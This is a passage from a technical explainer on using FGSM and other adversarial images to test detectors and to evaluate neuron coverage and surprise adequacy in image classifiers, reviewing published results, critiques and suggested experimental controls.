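One-step images are a sensible first test for a detector because they take little time to make. On the computer that Xu and colleagues used in 2017, an MNIST image took 0.002 seconds with FGSM and about 51 seconds with Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack. At those speeds, making nine targeted images for each of the 10,000 test digits would take three minutes with FGSM and 53 days with the slower attack. Speed is a weaker reason to choose FGSM over the plain iterative attack, which took 0.01 seconds per image and would finish the same job in 15 minutes.

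Test images made with plain targeted FGSM are reproducible because the method has no random start, step count or stopping rule. Anyone with the same weights, images, targets and ε gets the same attacked images, apart from rare rounding differences between machines. Two groups can test their detectors on the same images without exchanging large files, as long as they publish the classifier and the list of targets. Noisy copies of the images also need a published random seed.

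Testing a detector on FGSM images first can save a lot of work. The z-score detector caught a fifth of the FGSM images on MNIST, with a false positive rate of 14%, which is enough to show that it is inadequate in that setting without testing it against a slower attack. A detector that flags noisy copies as often as attacked images needs a redesign or a more modest description. One that passes both checks at several budgets is ready to be tested against iterative attacks, with the same threshold.

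## Using the images in studies of neuron coverage

Researchers also use attacked images to evaluate measures of how thorough a test set is. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. A neuron is one unit of a layer and computes a single number. Many studies add FGSM images to a clean test set, find that coverage rises, and take this as a sign that the measure is sensitive to faults. However, larger test sets and added noise can also raise coverage.

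### From code coverage to neuron coverage

A test can reveal a bug in an ordinary program only if it runs the faulty line. Programmers therefore measure statement coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for two levels of critical software.

Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every image runs the same code and the learned behaviour is in the weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The ten inputs executed all of the code every time, but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons instead:

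NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test images, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for image x, and t is a threshold the tester chooses. The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where the paper's text describes "for at least one x". Under the printed formula, a neuron would count as covered only if every image activated it, so adding images could never raise coverage.

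In this comparison, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs for each image to the range 0 to 1, and set t to 0.75. They tested three small convolutional networks, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which have 52, 148 and 268 neurons respectively. The full MNIST test set covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of these neurons.

Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5, where each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. They take this as evidence that neuron coverage reflects how many of the network's learned rules a test set exercises.

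### Sections, boundaries and strong activations

A single threshold treats an output of 0.76 and one of 5 alike. Ma and colleagues also object that neurons differ widely in their usual outputs, and that rescaling gives the same number a different meaning for each image. They instead record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training images, and divide this range into k equal sections. This gives three criteria:

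k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

boundary coverage = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

strong activation coverage = U / |N|

U is the number of neurons whose activation rises above its training range on at least one test image, and L is the number whose activation falls below that range on at least one test image.

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and k is 4. Four test images give outputs of 0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.6. The first two are in the lowest section, the third is in the highest, and the fourth is above the range. For this neuron alone, k-multisection coverage is 2/4, boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong activation coverage is 1.

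*DeepGauge* also defines top-k coverage, the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. A related measure counts top-k patterns, the different combinations of these most active neurons across all layers.

### Surprise adequacy

These criteria don't measure how far an output lies outside the training range. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare the outputs of all the chosen neurons, taken together, with those seen in training. They call the list of outputs for an image x its activation trace, a(x).

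The likelihood-based version estimates how common such a trace was among the m training images that the network assigns to the same class as x:

LSA(x) = −log[(1/m) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))]

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces are identical, so a trace far from all the training traces makes the sum small and LSA large.

The distance-based version first finds the training image with the nearest trace among those with the same predicted class, at distance dₐ. From that training image, it then measures the distance d_b to the nearest training trace of any other class:

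DSA(x) = dₐ / d_b

If dₐ is 6 and d_b is 8, DSA is 0.75. If an attack moves the trace so that dₐ is 12 and d_b is still 8, DSA is 1.5. Surprise coverage divides the scores from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that the test set fills. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, the original and attacked images fill two buckets, so surprise coverage is 50%.

The upper limit is needed because surprise has no maximum. Kim, Feldt and Yoo note that a very surprising image may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

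### Coverage before and after adding FGSM images

The usual experiment measures coverage on a clean test set, adds attacked images, and measures it again. Ma and colleagues did this with FGSM and three other attacks. Their printed FGSM formula is the untargeted one, and they give no ε, only that they used suggested or default settings. For the LeNet networks, they added 10,000 attacked digits to the 10,000 clean test digits. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, they used 5,000 photographs and attacked versions of them:

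| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 64.5% → 74.8% | 70.4% → 75.5% | 68.5% → 72.0% | 32.2% → 36.9% |
| Boundary | 43.3% → 47.1% | 9.1% → 12.2% | 8.6% → 10.5% | 2.8% → 8.7% |
| Strong activation | 38.5% → 42.3% | 13.5% → 16.2% | 14.9% → 16.4% | 4.6% → 10.5% |
| Top-1 | 61.5% → 61.5% | 62.2% → 63.5% | 49.3% → 53.7% | 58.8% → 61.5% |

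Basic neuron coverage hardly changed at any of four thresholds. Ma and colleagues conclude that their finer criteria capture a difference between clean and attacked images that basic coverage misses. They also conclude that higher coverage could improve the chance of finding faults, though it does not necessarily reveal new ones in either ordinary software or neural networks.

Some of these increases are small in absolute terms. On the three LeNet networks, strong activation coverage rises by two, four and four neurons.

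Some of the increase must also come from doubling the number of images. On LeNet-5, the 10,000 clean digits produced 9,684 different top-3 patterns, so nearly every image had its own. Adding the FGSM images raised the count to 19,361, but adding 10,000 new clean digits would probably have roughly doubled it too.

The same problem affects k-multisection coverage when k is large. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over its range, m images would cover on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵐ of its sections. With k = 10,000, this is 63% for 10,000 images and 86% for 20,000, even without an attack. Real outputs cluster, so the actual figures are lower. On LeNet-1, coverage with k = 10,000 rose from 37.3% to 48.6%. Without a clean set of the same size, nobody can tell how much of this increase came from the attack.

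Adding images from Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack left strong activation coverage unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which also suggests that the criteria respond to something other than errors. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack's smaller changes to the images disturb the network's internal activity less.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo added only 1,000 attacked images at a time to 10,000 clean ones, which makes the size of the set less important. They do not state ε or whether their FGSM was targeted. Their MNIST network had 320 neurons and was 99.31% accurate, and their CIFAR-10 network had 2,208 neurons and was 82.27% accurate. FGSM images came first:

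| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 42.73% → 42.73% | 26.15% → 26.28% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 68.42% → 70.96% | 28.77% → 29.30% |
| Boundary | 6.52% → 14.55% | 6.56% → 7.26% |
| Strong activation | 10.91% → 19.39% | 12.58% → 13.71% |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood | 29.50% → 34.90% | 46.20% → 54.70% |
| Surprise coverage, distance | 46.00% → 56.10% | 66.20% → 70.10% |

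A detector using distance-based surprise separated FGSM images from clean ones with an AUC of 98.34% on MNIST and 76.81% on CIFAR-10. Unlike a count of covered neurons, surprise therefore provides information about individual images. But attacks don't always increase surprise. By the likelihood-based measure, images from Carlini and Wagner's attack were less surprising than clean ones in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network.

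Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tested whether surprise helps to choose images for retraining. They retrained the MNIST network with 100 FGSM images at a time and measured its accuracy on the whole FGSM set. Accuracy rose from 11.65% to 15.60% with images from the lowest quarter of the distance-based surprise range, and to 27.69% with images from the full range. (The paper's text gives 28.69%, but its claimed improvement of 77.5% matches 27.69%.) With likelihood-based surprise, the full range gave the worst result of the four ranges tested, 23.70%, while the lowest quarter gave 25.81%. Choosing FGSM images with a wide range of surprise therefore does not reliably improve retraining more than choosing them from a narrower range.

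### A layer of ten neurons

An invented example shows why a rise in coverage can mislead. A layer has ten neurons, and a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds 0.5. One hundred clean digits activate neurons 1 to 6. The tester then adds either 100 FGSM images at ε = 0.3 or 100 copies with random noise of the same size:

| Images added | Covered neurons | Coverage | Errors among the added images |
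|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 6 | 60% | none added |
| 100 FGSM images | 1 to 8 | 80% | 70 |
| 100 noisy copies | 1 to 8 | 80% | 2 |

The noisy copies in the last row raise coverage as much as the adversarial images do but cause only two errors, compared with 70, so the rise is not evidence of faults. Without that row, the rise would seem to be linked to the 70 errors.

Such a result is easy to produce. Suppose neurons 7 and 8 each output five times the average brightness of 100 pixels in the black border. For clean digits, they output 0. At ε = 0.3, both FGSM and random noise brighten about half of these pixels by 0.3 and leave the rest black. The average brightness is then 0.15, so each neuron outputs 0.75, which is above the threshold. At ε = 0.1, each would output 0.25, which is below the threshold, so neither set of images would raise coverage.

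The finer criteria would not distinguish the two sets here. If the two neurons never went above 0.1 in training, each set would raise strong activation coverage by 2/10 and boundary coverage by 2/20. An attack that changed only pixels in the middle of the image could also cause 90 errors without activating a new neuron, leaving coverage at 60%.

### Evidence against coverage as a sign of faults

*DeepXplore* already contained signs that networks can still have faults when tests reach full neuron coverage. The complete test set for its networks that detect malicious PDF files reached 100% neuron coverage. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs on which these networks disagreed. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports faulty behaviour after neuron coverage reached 100%.

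*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples exist throughout the space that the finer criteria divide up, while natural images are very sparse in it. It argues that earlier studies credited coverage with finding faults that more likely came from a search designed to find adversarial examples. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports little connection between coverage and robustness across 100 networks trained for the study.

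The most detailed criticism comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two attacks that rewards more even activity within a layer, which raises neuron coverage. The attacks were Carlini and Wagner's and projected gradient descent, both untargeted, with ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the latter. Using eight networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and steering a car, they made 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They then correlated coverage with three properties of the test sets:

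| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over output classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating images. They are weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of an existing test set, because the added term competes with the attack's aim and could lower its success that way. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

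Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that coverage-guided generation was less effective than ordinary gradient-based attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study and confirmed this. A tester who only wants many misclassified images is therefore better off with a targeted or untargeted iterative attack. Yang and colleagues also found that adversarial retraining did not repair the faults that coverage-guided methods had found.

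Another objection is that researchers have mostly validated coverage criteria on adversarial images, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. A criterion that is sensitive to these images may still fail to find faults in sets of natural images. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) measured several criteria with one tool and found many of them insensitive to functional diversity and to a test set's ability to find defects.

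*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. For example, if all the training digits are upright, an upright test set could activate every feature the network learned without testing how the network handles tilted digits.

### What targeted images add

None of these studies reports using targeted FGSM, but it would let the tester choose which wrong classes appear. In an untargeted attack, the network and the noise determine them. For example, when Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022) ran untargeted FGSM on MNIST in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, their network labelled most of the images as 8s above ε = 0.55.

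A large number of errors may therefore represent only one kind of failure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) measures the diversity of failures by counting the wrong classes that appear, and uses entropy to separate test sets with equal counts. Harel-Canada and colleagues use a related measure, Pielou's evenness, which divides the entropy by its largest possible value:

evenness = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

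Here p_c is the share of predictions for class c, and C is the number of classes. If 900 errors are spread equally over ten classes, the evenness is 1. If 630 of the errors are predictions of 8 and each of the other nine classes gets 30, the evenness is 0.55, although every class appears among the wrong predictions in both sets.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that some classes have higher neuron coverage by default, and that raising coverage biases predictions towards those classes. In an untargeted experiment, a change in coverage may therefore only reflect a change in the mix of predicted classes.

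Targeted images let a tester vary the diversity of failures while keeping the number of errors fixed. The tester could take 100 images of each digit except 8 and attack each image twice at the same ε, once with 8 as the target and once with targets spread evenly over each digit's nine wrong classes. The tester would then keep only the originals for which both attacks produced their target class. This gives two sets with the same original images, ε and number of errors. If a coverage criterion responds to the diversity of failures, the second set should score higher.

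One-step attacks may leave too few images for this comparison, because they miss hard targets at any ε. A targeted iterative attack can supply the missing images, but the tester then has to use it for both sets, since the two kinds of attack add different noise. Removing the failed images could also make the spread of targets uneven again, so the tester should check the spread after filtering.

The target matters even more for surprise adequacy, which compares each image with training images of its predicted class. An attacked 7 is compared with the training 3s if the network classifies it as a 3, but with the training 7s if the attack fails. Studies should therefore report surprise scores, like detection rates, separately for images classified as the target, images classified as another wrong digit, and failed attacks.

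### Controls for a coverage experiment

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a rise in coverage:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Add as many new clean images as attacked ones | The test set is simply larger |
| Add noisy copies with the same ε and clipping | Any noise of this size activates new neurons |
| Add successful and failed attacks separately | The perturbation raises coverage even without an error |
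| Use the same mix of target classes in each set | The predicted classes have changed |
| Repeat with several thresholds and values of k | The result depends on one setting |
| Add clean images that the network gets wrong | The criterion responds only to artificial faults |

On MNIST, the tester can hold back half of the test set to supply the new clean images. Training images are unsuitable because they define the ranges, so they can never fall outside them. All the added sets should be the same size and, where the control allows it, ideally made from the same originals.

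Suppose 2,000 clean images give a coverage of 60%. Adding 1,000 more clean images raises it to 63%. Adding 1,000 noisy copies instead raises it to 70%, 1,000 failed attacks to 71%, and 1,000 successful attacks to 72%. The usual experiment would show a rise of 12 points, but successful attacks raise coverage only 1 point more than failed ones. Even that difference may come from the original images, since some digits are easier to attack than others. Repeating the comparison on many random selections would show whether the difference is more than chance.

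These controls show what a criterion reacts to. Finding out whether it helps a tester requires a further experiment that draws many test sets of the same size from one large pool and checks whether those with higher coverage contain more faults, or more kinds of fault. For a method that generates images, the comparison should include a gradient-based attack with the same budget and computing time.

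### How supporters of coverage reply

A supporter of neuron coverage could object to the noise control. In ordinary software, passing tests also count towards coverage, because the aim is to exercise the program whether or not it fails. By that standard, noisy digits that activate two new neurons are useful tests even if the network classifies them all correctly. This is a fair defence of coverage as a record of what a test set has exercised, but it also means that a rise in coverage after adding FGSM images is no evidence that coverage finds faults.

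Supporters also have evidence that does not depend on adversarial examples. *DeepTest* (2017), which tests networks for self-driving cars, found that neuron coverage varied with the steering angle and the type of image change, such as rotation or blur. It concludes that coverage tracks the diversity of inputs and outputs. This supports using coverage to spread tests over different situations, but it doesn't show that the extra situations expose more faults.

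Pei and colleagues tested whether aiming for coverage makes test images more diverse. Their tool, DeepXplore, changes an image by gradient steps until several networks disagree about it, and can also reward activating an unused neuron. In three runs on MNIST, this reward raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and average diversity by 7% to 30%, while the number of images causing disagreement fell by about a tenth. They argue that fewer, more varied images are better than many that cause disagreement for the same reason. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its original, so a larger change counts as more diversity even if every image changes in the same way.

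Other supporters accept that the early criteria are too crude. *NPC* (2022) argues that a coarse criterion can miss parts of a network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of images. It proposes covering the paths of neurons that lead to a decision, as a closer match to the branches of a program.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* proposes neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. NLC averages the absolute values of the variances and covariances in each layer, then adds up these averages. It needs no threshold, and its authors report that it outperforms earlier criteria.

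Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion. Adding a test should never lower coverage, but it can lower NLC. If two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

NLC's designers avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the final value then depends on the order of the images. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when testing is complete.

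Their review also criticises how NLC's designers compared criteria. The designers assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage and judged each criterion by whether it ranked the sets that way. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that coverage and diversity are different, so the assumed ranking may be wrong. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote the review, had earlier proposed a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

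*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) argues for treating small distortions and natural changes to an image as separate testing problems, because they have different mathematical properties. On that view, even a well-controlled result on FGSM images would be weak evidence about rotated or badly lit digits.

### Another measure called coverage

Venkatesh and Steinbach use the word "coverage" for something unrelated to neurons. Their measure, which comes from research on image generators, describes how well a batch of images spans a set of reference images. It treats each image as a point in space, with one dimension per pixel, and draws a sphere around each reference image that reaches to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The measures are then:

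coverage = (reference spheres that contain at least one image from the batch) / (all reference spheres)

density = (1 / (5m)) × Σ (reference spheres that contain image j), summed over the m images in the batch

Coverage lies between 0 and 1, but density can exceed 1 if the batch's images cluster where many spheres overlap. Both can be computed on pixels without the classifier.

To test whether these measures can reveal an attack, Venkatesh and Steinbach trained an MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy and set aside 2,100 digits. They attacked these digits using untargeted FGSM with perturbation sizes ε from 0 to 1. Clean digits had a coverage of 0.39 and a density of 0.997. As ε grew, coverage rose to 0.46, returned to its clean value at ε = 0.28 and then kept falling. Density also rose at first, and fell below its clean value at ε = 0.38.

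Venkatesh and Steinbach give a geometric explanation for the early rise. Small steps move the digits into more of the reference spheres, and larger steps move them out again. A monitor using only coverage would therefore miss a batch attacked at about 0.28, close to the common MNIST budget of 0.3. Density was still above its clean value there, so the two measures work better together.

They also mixed attacked and clean images, and report that both measures shifted noticeably once attacked images made up at least 25% of the batch. Like Grosse and colleagues' statistical test, the method flags the batch without identifying the attacked images. Coverage also depends on the number of images, so the clean comparison batch must be the same size. Because the pixel version doesn't use the classifier's answers, random noise or a different scanner might shift both measures too, so this method should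 also be tested on noisy copies.
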